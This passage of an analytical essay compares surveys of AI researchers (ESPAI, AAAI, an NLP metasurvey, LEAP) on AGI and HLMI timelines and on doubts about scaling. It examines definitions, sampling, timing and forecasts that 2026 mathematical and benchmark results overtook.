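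In 2023, AI Impacts recorded answers of "never" as 100 million years, so they add almost nothing to the averaged curve for this century or the next. If a fifth of respondents had said that some occupation would never be automatable, the combined forecast would have reached 50% only when the other four-fifths averaged 62.5%. Such a minority can delay the FAOL date by decades, even if most respondents' forecasts are much earlier.

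The gap between HLMI and FAOL has also changed from survey to survey:

| Survey | 50% chance of FAOL by | Years after the HLMI date |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2116 | 69 |

The gap is much smaller at the early end of the forecasts. The 2023 forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037.

The 48-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues found p = .0052 among respondents who named years for given probabilities. But the forecast date had moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, so the 2023 date was only 20 years earlier than the 2016 one. If AI Impacts had asked only about occupations, its 2022 survey would have shown the forecast date for AGI moving later.

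Sarma and colleagues say that forecasts have moved in the same direction across definitions, though by very different amounts. This is true of the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but between the previous survey and the 2022 one, the HLMI date barely moved and the FAOL date moved later.

### A system that proves theorems but cannot wire a house

A system could prove famous theorems and finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day, but still be unable to wire a house or learn a new job over several months. AI already proved famous theorems in 2026.

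A system that could prove every open conjecture in mathematics but could not install the wiring in a house would not qualify as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Installing the wiring is one of the 39 individual tasks in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), and failing at one task is enough to rule a system out. The system would also fall short of full automation of labor (FAOL), because electricians would still be needed.

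HLMI depends on the last task AI masters, so a famous proof shows only that mathematics was not that task. Still, researchers had expected mathematics to be difficult. In Grace and colleagues' results, respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. Someone who shared that expectation in 2023 might reasonably have taken a famous proof as a sign that HLMI was close.

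Under LEAP's definition, the wiring doesn't matter. The inability to learn a new job might not matter either, because the definition compares AI with professionals who already know their work. A system that came fully trained for every office occupation could pass without being able to learn another. But it would fail if more than a tenth of the useful tasks in some occupation were beyond it because they required knowledge that people pick up on the job, such as what a particular client wants or why a company abandoned its last plan.

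The theorems and the software also leave most occupations untested, so the system might be very bad at teaching or managing a budget. LEAP's own forecasts suggest that panelists expected AGI to come long after AI could do substantial software work. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. The median expert gave even odds of this by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Both groups' median years for AGI, assuming it comes before 2100, were about two decades later.

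Respondents to the AAAI survey could agree about everything the system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, depending on the definition they had in mind. Someone using the Live Science definition would say no, since the system cannot learn as people do. Someone thinking of human cognition in Landymore's sense might be more impressed by the theorems, though learning is surely part of cognition. A third might apply Alan Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass as human in a written conversation. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, says machines can already do this.

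In 2023, a group of researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, their critics largely agreed with them about what the model could do but disagreed about whether that counted as general intelligence.

The NLP survey's scaling statement sets yet another standard, because it covers only the important problems in language processing. A system that solved all of them would make the statement true even if it couldn't wire a house. It would need to prove theorems only where doing so involved a problem in language processing.

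### What the definitions can explain

A difference in definitions probably doesn't explain the apparent contradiction. A stricter definition makes success by any method less likely and pushes the expected date later, so the AAAI respondents would need to have had a stricter idea of AGI than the ESPAI respondents had of HLMI. But HLMI is already very strict, and most people's idea of AGI is probably less so, since few would insist that a machine do every physical task more cheaply than human workers.

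If the AAAI respondents had a less demanding target in mind than HLMI, the ESPAI target, the puzzle is harder to resolve. Suppose that any system good enough to be HLMI would also count as AGI. Then anyone who thinks scaling is unlikely to produce AGI must think it at least as unlikely to produce HLMI, and the 76% would be a minimum for the share who doubted that scaling would reach HLMI. A difference between the two surveys' targets therefore does not, by itself, weaken the argument.

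Differing definitions can explain the conflict between the surveys only if AGI requires something that HLMI does not. The most plausible such requirement is efficient learning. A machine that needed thousands of times more practice than a person but, once trained, did every task better and more cheaply would be HLMI, because ESPAI's definition concerns results and cost. It would not be very intelligent by Chollet's standard. A researcher who held that standard could expect scaling to produce HLMI by 2047 and still tell AAAI that scaling was unlikely to produce AGI. Some respondents may have thought this way, but the survey results don't show how many.

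A difference in definitions also cannot explain why the HLMI date moved, because AI Impacts used the same definition in 2022 and 2023. At most, respondents may have read it differently. After a year of using ChatGPT, a researcher who saw "every task" might have thought first of writing and programming, and less of plumbing. That would move the date earlier even if the researcher's beliefs about plumbing had not changed. But this is less likely to be the main cause, because the FAOL date also moved earlier, and those respondents had been prompted to think about surgeons and truck drivers.

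Comparing ESPAI with LEAP also shows that definitions alone do not determine the forecast dates. LEAP's definition should produce a clearly earlier date than ESPAI's because it leaves out physical work, accepts a higher cost and allows the machine to fail at up to a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. LEAP's experts also answered two and a half years after ESPAI's respondents, when AI could do far more. Yet their median year is 2050, or roughly 2057 once the chance that AGI does not come before 2100 is included.

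Other parts of LEAP's question make its threshold harder to meet. The system has to be on sale, beat the 90th percentile, and be recognized as existing by most of the panel. The first condition probably adds little difficulty, since a company with a machine that outperformed most professionals would have strong reason to sell it. The other two could add more, but they seem unlikely to outweigh the exclusion of all physical work unless respondents to both surveys expected robots to follow soon after a machine that could do everything else. Sarma and colleagues similarly conclude that definitions account for much of the apparent disagreement among AGI forecasts, but that people with similar training and the same data often disagree widely even when they use the same definition.

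## Who answered each survey

Premise 4 also says that the surveys asked the same kind of people. If AAAI had reached mainly sceptics and AI Impacts mainly enthusiasts, their results could differ without any researcher holding conflicting views. The three main samples did differ:

| | AAAI survey | NLP Community Metasurvey | ESPAI 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could answer | The AAAI community | Authors of at least two recent papers at the main NLP venues | Authors of 2022 papers at six AI venues |
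| Respondents | 475 | 327 | 2,778 |
| Share of the target group | Not given | 5% | 15% |
| Academia | 67% | 73% | Not given |
| Companies | 19% | 22% | Less likely to reply than others |
| North America | 53% | 58% (US alone) | 26% |
| Asia | 20% | 8% (with the Pacific) | 39% |
| Incentive | Not given | $10 to a charity | $50 |

The regional figures are only roughly comparable, because ESPAI's show where respondents took their undergraduate degrees.

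### How the surveys found people

AI Impacts collected about 21,800 authors' names, found email addresses for 92% of them and reached 18,459 working addresses. In a pilot, it offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The group offered money replied much more often, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. It described the survey in the invitation only as being about the future of AI progress, because more detail might have given people with strong opinions more reason to answer. The emails did link to earlier ESPAI surveys, so recipients could still find out more.

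The NLP survey relied much more on volunteers. Michael and colleagues wrote to the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), handed out flyers and stickers at its Dublin conference, posted on Twitter, Slack and WeChat, and sent personal invitations to 568 senior authors. Of the respondents, 37% had heard about the survey through Twitter. The United States accounted for 58% of respondents but only 35% of ACL members, while Asia and the Pacific accounted for 8% of respondents and 26% of members.

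AAAI's respondents came from a broader community than researchers who had recently published papers. Most listed AI as a primary field, but AAAI reports that some also named subjects such as neuroscience, philosophy or economics. About 20% were students, compared with 35% in the NLP survey. Respondents to both surveys came mostly from universities, so an academic majority can't explain the scepticism of AAAI's respondents unless a much smaller share of ESPAI's respondents were academics.

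### Authors who publish at AAAI

ESPAI partly tests whether the AAAI community expects later dates. In 2022, AI Impacts invited a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences, and 738 people answered. In 2023, it invited everyone it could reach from those two conferences and added ICLR, IJCAI, AAAI's own conference and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

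Grace and colleagues compared forecasts from respondents at the original venues with those from the added venues. The 50% date for HLMI differed by about three months. For 35 of the 38 other milestones compared, the dates were less than seven months apart. The largest difference was 6.3 years, for FAOL, which is small compared with the 48-year shift in that forecast.

On this evidence, researchers who publish at AAAI do not give much later dates than others. If they were typical of the people AAAI surveyed, those respondents would probably have given dates close to ESPAI's.

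The quarter-year figure is more precise than the data can support. When Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 forecasts, the uncertainty was about five years in either direction. The venue comparison used more answers, but chance could still have hidden a difference of a few years.

Pooling all four added venues could also hide a larger difference. If AAAI authors made up a third of the added group and expected HLMI ten years later than authors at NeurIPS and ICML, the other two-thirds would have to expect it about five years earlier to cancel this out. That is possible, especially if authors at ICLR, which specialises in deep learning, are more optimistic than most. The groups also overlapped, since 529 people had published in both sets of venues.

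AI Impacts invited only people who had published a paper in 2022, whereas AAAI's community may include people who had not published for years or who mainly use AI in other work. AI Impacts also did not ask about scaling, so its results can't show whether AAAI authors doubted current methods more than NeurIPS authors did.

### Who did not reply to ESPAI

Because 85% of invited authors did not reply, the people who did might have had unusual views. Grace and colleagues checked this by comparing public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. The largest difference was in employment, with people working in industry 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women were 66% as common among respondents, although they made up only about one in ten of either group. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as invited authors in general.

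These gaps matter only if the missing people would have given different dates. Grace and colleagues found no significant relationship between the dates respondents gave for HLMI and either their citations or their time in the field, and they report no effect of employer. Women tended to expect less extreme consequences from HLMI, both good and bad, but that is a separate question from when it will arrive.

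Even if company researchers did expect HLMI much sooner, their absence would have had little effect. Suppose they made up 30% of the non-respondents and would have given dates ten years earlier than everyone else. They would then have made up about 18% of respondents. Raising their share to 30% would move the average date about a year earlier, which would slightly widen the apparent conflict with AAAI's result.

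Researchers with a special interest in AGI don't appear to have dominated ESPAI. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when something like HLMI would arrive. Even if all of them had been certain that it would come by 2047, the other respondents would have had to give it an average probability of about 46% for the combined forecast to reach 50%.

### Where respondents studied

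Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. In ESPAI's 2016 and 2022 surveys, people with Asian degrees also gave earlier dates than those with North American degrees. This matters when comparing the results with AAAI's survey, because about 39% of respondents in Grace and colleagues' regional comparison (624 of 1,609) had Asian degrees, whereas only 20% of AAAI's respondents were from Asia.

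A rough correction is possible. Reducing the Asian share from 39% to 20% moves 19% of the sample from the group with earlier dates to the group with later ones. The average date then moves later by

(0.39 − 0.20) × 11 ≈ 2.1 years

or from 2047 to about 2049. Removing everyone with an Asian degree would add only 4.3 years, giving a date of about 2051.

The calculation treats the headline date as a simple average of two groups' dates, although AI Impacts averages probability curves. It also assumes that respondents from Asia would differ from the others by 11 years in AAAI's sample too, and that the mix of other regions would stay the same. AAAI's regional figures probably reflect where people live or work. Many researchers with Asian degrees work in North America, so more than 20% of AAAI's respondents may have studied in Asia, in which case the correction should be less than two years.

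It is unclear why respondents with Asian degrees gave earlier dates. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The few who were familiar with the Chinese research community reported widespread scepticism there about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep building better successors. One professor from China said that Chinese companies were more interested in making money from applications. These accounts don't contradict the survey, since someone can expect HLMI fairly soon without expecting an explosion, and Asia is much larger than China. But they are a reason to doubt that a general Asian optimism about AI explains the 11-year difference.

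### A group selected for its beliefs

A survey of AI safety leaders shows that the choice of sample can affect results much more when people's beliefs influence whether they are in it. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) asked attendees for the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 2033. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and 73% of respondents gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. Nobody gave a year later than 2045, whereas about 15% of the ESPAI respondents who were asked to name a year for a 50% chance of HLMI gave 2073 or later.

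Some of the 14-year difference between 2033 and 2047 arises because the safety leaders answered more than two years after the ESPAI respondents and used a definition of AGI that was easier to meet than HLMI. Their definition required AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The choice of respondents probably also contributes, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on its dangers. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away will probably choose another career and never be invited to such a summit.

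Selection of this kind can have a large effect on a survey's results even if no one changes their mind. Suppose a fifth of AI researchers expect AGI by 2035, and they are 11 times as likely as the rest to become safety leaders. Out of every 1,000 researchers, the 200 with early dates would then carry a weight of 2,200 against 800 for the others, so they would make up 73% of safety leaders, the same share as in the survey. The figure of 11 is illustrative, and respondents may also have learned things that most researchers had not considered. But the survey's early dates can't be taken as the view of AI researchers in general.

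The answers weakly support this explanation. Safety leaders who expected AGI sooner tended to see a higher risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, although the correlation was only −0.25 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). This pattern would be expected if believing AGI is near makes people more worried and worry draws them into the field.

ESPAI shows a similar pattern. Among respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 71% gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about the subject might make people more worried, or that worried people might think about it more.

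### Training, employers and doubts about scaling

Researchers who have spent their careers on logic or linguistics have a reason to doubt scaling, because they may know of problems that language models handle badly. They also have an interest in doubting it, since its success could make their expertise less valuable. Company researchers may have seen models improve before outsiders could use them, but their employers have invested heavily in those models. The surveys can't separate reasons from interests, but they give some evidence about whether these groups think differently.

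In the AAAI survey, 79% of the people who answered the reasoning questions said the topic was relevant to their own research, including 44.7% who called it very relevant. Many of those who wanted a large share of symbolic AI may therefore have been judging the importance of their own subject. Only 23.7% said that a process needs a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, so most were not insisting on formal logic. The AAAI chapter describes the respondents as too uninterested in formal methods and suggests an effort "to better communicate the importance and success" of such techniques. Some panel members may have wanted to promote these methods, but that is not evidence about why the 76% doubted scaling.

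Michael and colleagues found that NLP researchers who thought linguistic structure was necessary were also more likely to think the field focused too much on scale. The correlation was moderate (0.34), and it doesn't show that training in linguistics caused either belief. An engineer without that training might hold both after watching language models fail.

There was a stronger correlation (0.43) between the belief that the field focused too much on scale and the belief that private firms had too much influence. Some academics may resent a style of research that they can't afford. They may also think that companies have led the field towards a method with serious limits, in which case their complaint about influence follows from their doubts about scale.

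Academics were more likely than respondents from industry to think private firms had too much influence (82% versus 58%). Views on scaling were much less closely related to employer. The ten strongest correlations between respondents' backgrounds and their answers ranged from 0.19 to 0.25 in size, and none involved the statements that scaling would be enough or that there was too much focus on scale. Any correlation between employer and those two answers was therefore no stronger than about 0.19.

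Most company researchers in the AAAI survey would still have doubted scaling even if the gap between them and academics had been 24 points, as large as the NLP survey's gap on corporate influence. The AAAI survey had about 78 academics for every 22 company researchers, so with a gap that size, an overall figure of 76% implies that about 81% of academics and 57% of company researchers doubted scaling.

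The gap could be much larger at the companies building the most advanced models. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed seven current researchers at these companies, four former ones and nine academics, among others. They asked about the path to AI that can contribute meaningfully to developing frontier models, which differs from AGI but raises a similar question about methods. Current company researchers mostly saw a clear path through incremental improvements. Academics more often saw fundamental obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs, although one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

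The interviewees' explanations for the divide resemble the selection in the safety survey. Some company researchers said that "deep believers" often left universities to join the leading laboratories, which would make the remaining academics more sceptical even if nobody changed their mind. Others described pressures within each community. One professor said that academics who don't criticise an idea seem to know too little about it, and a PhD student said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A former company researcher said that people inside the laboratories had repeatedly seen arguments against further progress turn out to be false.

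More sceptical interviewees pointed out that companies have an incentive to exaggerate because they answer to investors. This is a good reason to discount public announcements, but it explains less about what researchers told Field and colleagues, who kept the researchers' names confidential. An employee might still come to believe the company's story, especially after giving up an academic career to work there.

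Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part, and many came through personal contacts or had published on self-improving AI. The interviews suggest why the two communities might disagree, but not how widespread the disagreement is. In LEAP's larger panel, experts' occupations explained little of their disagreement about AI's future. Even if researchers at the leading companies believe in scaling far more than academics do, their views are unlikely to explain ESPAI's early dates, because industry researchers were the group most clearly under-represented among its respondents.

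## When each survey was taken and which AI models existed

The two headline results don't meet another condition in Premise 4, that the surveys took place at about the same time. AI Impacts closed its survey on 24 October 2023, and AAAI presumably polled its community roughly eight to sixteen months later, between the summer of 2024 and early March 2025. Companies released the first reasoning models in between.

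The table lists the surveys and the main AI model releases by date. Grace and colleagues give the exact dates for ESPAI, and the Forecasting Research Institute gives those for LEAP's eighth wave.

| Date | Survey | AI models released |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2022 | NLP Community Metasurvey | |
| 12 June–3 August 2022 | ESPAI, second survey | |
| November 2022 | | ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | | GPT-4 |
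| 5–24 October 2023 | ESPAI, third survey | |
| 2024 | ESPAI, fourth survey | |
| Summer 2024–early March 2025 | AAAI survey | o1-preview (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), early reasoning models |
| June–August 2025 | LEAP, Wave 1 | |
| November–December 2025 | LEAP, Wave 4 | GPT-5.2 |
| 20 April–11 May 2026 | LEAP, Wave 8 | Claude Mythos Preview (April) |
| Autumn 2026 | | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra |

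### Doubt came before the earlier dates

The two surveys closest in time both ran in mid-2022, within weeks of each other. In one, 83% of language researchers rejected the claim that scaling would solve every important problem in their field. In the other, machine learning researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060. The surveys asked about different goals, but their results would not have seemed to conflict at the time, because most language researchers doubted that scaling would be enough and the forecast date for HLMI was 38 years away.

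This order rules out the explanation that researchers first moved their dates earlier in the excitement over ChatGPT and only later began to doubt scaling. They might still have become more hopeful about scaling in 2023 and lost that hope by the time of the AAAI survey. But if they had lost it during 2024, forecast dates would probably have moved later again, and AI Impacts summarised its 2024 results as "sooner than we thought".

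The time between the surveys therefore probably doesn't help resolve the conflict. AAAI's survey didn't ask for dates, but if forecasts were still moving earlier in 2024, its respondents would have given dates somewhat before 2047. Those dates would be harder to reconcile with their doubts about scaling.

### No earlier figure to compare with the 76%

AAAI's 76% can't by itself show a change in attitude among researchers, though New Scientist described it as one. That would require an earlier result from the same question, and nobody is known to have asked a pathway question twice in the same words. The closest earlier result is from the 2022 survey of language researchers, which doesn't suggest that scepticism was new. Its question was too different from AAAI's to show whether scepticism later grew or shrank.

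New Scientist may have been right about company leaders and investors. They talked about scaling with great confidence in 2023, and some of them may have become less confident. Even the language researchers had greatly overestimated their colleagues' belief in scaling, and anyone with the same mistaken impression would take the AAAI result for a reversal.

AI Impacts has repeated its question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) since 2016, so its forecast dates can be compared over time. The claim that dates moved earlier while doubt persisted therefore combines a measured change in forecasts with two separate observations of doubt. Scepticism could have risen sharply, fallen, or done both between those observations.

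### How "current approaches" changed

In mid-2022, scaling up a language model mostly meant training a larger neural network on more text to predict the next word better. Developers already used people's ratings to adjust a model after this stage, called pre-training, but pre-training took up nearly all the computing. Over the next three years, two additions became standard. One was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, in which a model attempts a mathematics problem or a program many times and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The other was longer reasoning at run time, which distinguishes reasoning models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced a 2026 model, credits reinforcement learning alongside pre-training.

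The additions seem to have mattered a great deal. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, reports that the length of the tasks AI can complete grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year later on. The post predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. For example, if reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's computing, the company can increase it tenfold by buying 9% more computing. If it uses half, a tenfold increase requires five and a half times as much computing in total.

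A researcher might have doubted scaling in 2022 because they thought models couldn't work through a problem step by step. By early 2025, current approaches arguably included that ability, so the same researcher could have told AAAI that scaling was likely to succeed while still holding the same beliefs about what AGI needs. Another researcher might have given the same doubtful answer both times, but for different reasons, first because predicting text seemed too shallow and later because reinforcement learning needs answers that a computer can check.

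Even repeating AAAI's question word for word would not measure a single opinion over time, because "current approaches" means whatever is current when the survey is taken. A majority could also doubt current approaches in every survey and be right each time. Suppose AGI needs three more advances, which arrive in 2028, 2034 and 2040. A well-informed researcher should say in 2026, 2030 and 2036 that scaling up current approaches won't be enough, even though AGI is getting closer. A high level of doubt in 2025 is therefore compatible with either a long wait or the last missing advance arriving within a few years.

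### The mathematics problem expected in 2050

ESPAI's forecasts for particular tasks are easier to check than its forecast for HLMI. In 2023, AI Impacts added a task in which an AI system receives a list of mathematics problems that have stayed open for many years (the survey's example is the Millennium Prize problems) and must "solve one without more input from humans". Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2050, the latest date for any of the 39 tasks.

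The date for the mathematics task was three years later than the date for HLMI, which requires machines to do every task. Each respondent gave dates for only four of the 39 tasks, so most of the people who gave a date for HLMI never saw the mathematics question. Those who saw it may have noticed a difficulty that the others overlooked.

AI began to produce results of this kind in autumn 2026. The amount of human guidance varied:

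- **6 October: OpenAI's manuscripts.** OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.
- **26 October: quantum Yang–Mills theory.** OpenAI released an AI proof that this theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The expert committee that accepted the proof said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it.
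- **20 November: the Riemann hypothesis.** Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of this 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. In Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.
- **2 December: the invariant subspace problem.** Anthropic posted a paper, signed by Claude, that settles this decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it.

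The Riemann hypothesis is the kind of problem AI Impacts had in mind, but Alpöge's guidance means the proof doesn't strictly meet the condition about human input. OpenAI's October run is closest to the survey's set-up of a long list of problems and almost no further help, so it meets the milestone if at least one of the problems solved was important enough. The invariant subspace result also meets it if nobody steered the model before it found the argument, since checking a finished proof doesn't count as human input. Drawing on earlier human work, as the Yang–Mills proof did, shouldn't disqualify a result either, because human mathematicians do the same.

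The milestone therefore very probably arrived in 2026, about 24 years before 2050, the year by which respondents had given it even odds. That is a large miss, but a 50% chance by 2050 still leaves some chance of arrival by 2026. If the chance were the same every year, even odds over 27 years would imply about a 7% chance within the first three (1 − 0.5^(3/27)).

They had expected a related achievement slightly sooner. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2045 AI would routinely prove theorems good enough for top journals, but the AI would also have to come up with the theorems. The four results above answer questions people had already asked, so they leave this second forecast largely untested.

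### How long a task AI can complete

LEAP's panelists have also made forecasts that events overtook, some within weeks. One concerned the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve relating an AI system's chance of success to the length of the task. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success 80% of the time. Task length here is a measure of difficulty, so a three-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works for three hours.

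When Wave 8 opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, 18 days into the survey, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was more than four-fifths of the way from 1.5 hours to the median expert's year-end forecast.

The experts' forecast implied that the length of tasks AI can finish would double about every seven months, matching METR's older estimate. The newer trend was much faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was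 doubling every 3.6 months.

Faisal doesn't give the success rate for the working-week figure, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the experts' 3.4 hours. But Faisal also reports a calculation by the investor Ramez Naam that uses the 80% success level. Naam estimated that OpenAI's models had a horizon of about 16 minutes on real-world tasks, and found that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 times higher. That implies a horizon of nearly 11 hours on METR's kind of task, which is about three times what the experts had expected and longer than the eight hours the median expert had expected by 2030.

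ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time hardly changed. The 11-hour horizon could therefore be as short as 4.8 hours, but the experts' median looks too low even then.

People who follow these measurements closely also underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, one model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra, who had since joined METR, thought the prediction was much too conservative.

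The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that LEAP's experts also underestimated progress on a set of hard programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss is less dramatic than it sounds because the set had only 15 problems, according to a note below the post. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

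### Early and late forecasters did about equally well

If people who expect AGI soon understood AI better than those who expect it later, they should have made better short-term predictions. The research group Epoch AI checked this with a survey that 421 people took around the start of 2025, mostly readers of the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. They predicted the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of the year:

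| Benchmark | Score when people made their forecasts | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Those who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores than those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected HLMI later did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

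This is a weak test of the views in ESPAI, because half of these respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, so most of the "late" group would have counted as early in ESPAI. Still, a year of benchmark scores did little to settle which group had the better date. Epoch AI suggests this may be because someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect a long wait for HLMI, if they think benchmarks are weak evidence of how close it is. Epoch AI names this view of benchmarks as a crucial difference between forecasters with earlier dates and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has publicly argued that HLMI is several decades away.

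### What the misses say about dates and doubts

Where experts' forecasts in ESPAI and LEAP were wrong, it was mostly because AI improved faster than they expected. That is some reason to think their dates for AGI are also too late. But AI solving a mathematics problem 24 years earlier than forecast doesn't mean HLMI will also arrive 24 years early, because HLMI requires AI to master every task.

Models are still weak at judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR had models design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the results useful, although a recent model came close and models from a year earlier had fallen clearly short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard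 Epoch AI expects of its employees.

LEAP's eighth wave closed nearly five months before OpenAI posted its manuscripts, so the survey's date of 2050 can't reflect anything researchers learned from the mathematical results of autumn 2026.

Doubts about scaling are harder to check against events because AAAI's respondents made no dated prediction. A respondent who thought that current methods would never produce original mathematics was wrong. But a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not refute the view that these methods will never learn continually from experience, or exercise good judgment where nobody can check the answer.

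The models that found the proofs came after years of changes to training, so a respondent who had regarded reinforcement learning as an addition to scaling could take the proofs as confirmation that the addition was necessary. Reinforcement learning also works unusually well in mathematics because a computer can check the answers, and success there doesn't automatically carry over to other work, or even to other technical subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's combined measure of mathematical ability but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on the equivalent measure for software.

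Still, most doubters should probably have become a little less doubtful. Suppose a researcher gave scaling a 20% chance of being enough for AGI. They thought that proofs like these had a 60% chance of arriving by 2026 if scaling was enough, and a 30% chance if it wasn't. After seeing the proofs, they should raise the 20% to

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 33%

and could still tell AAAI that scaling was "unlikely" to produce AGI. To reach even odds, they would have to think the proofs four times as likely if scaling was enough as if it wasn't. Someone who had always expected mathematics to fall early, whatever happened elsewhere, would have no reason to change their answer at all.
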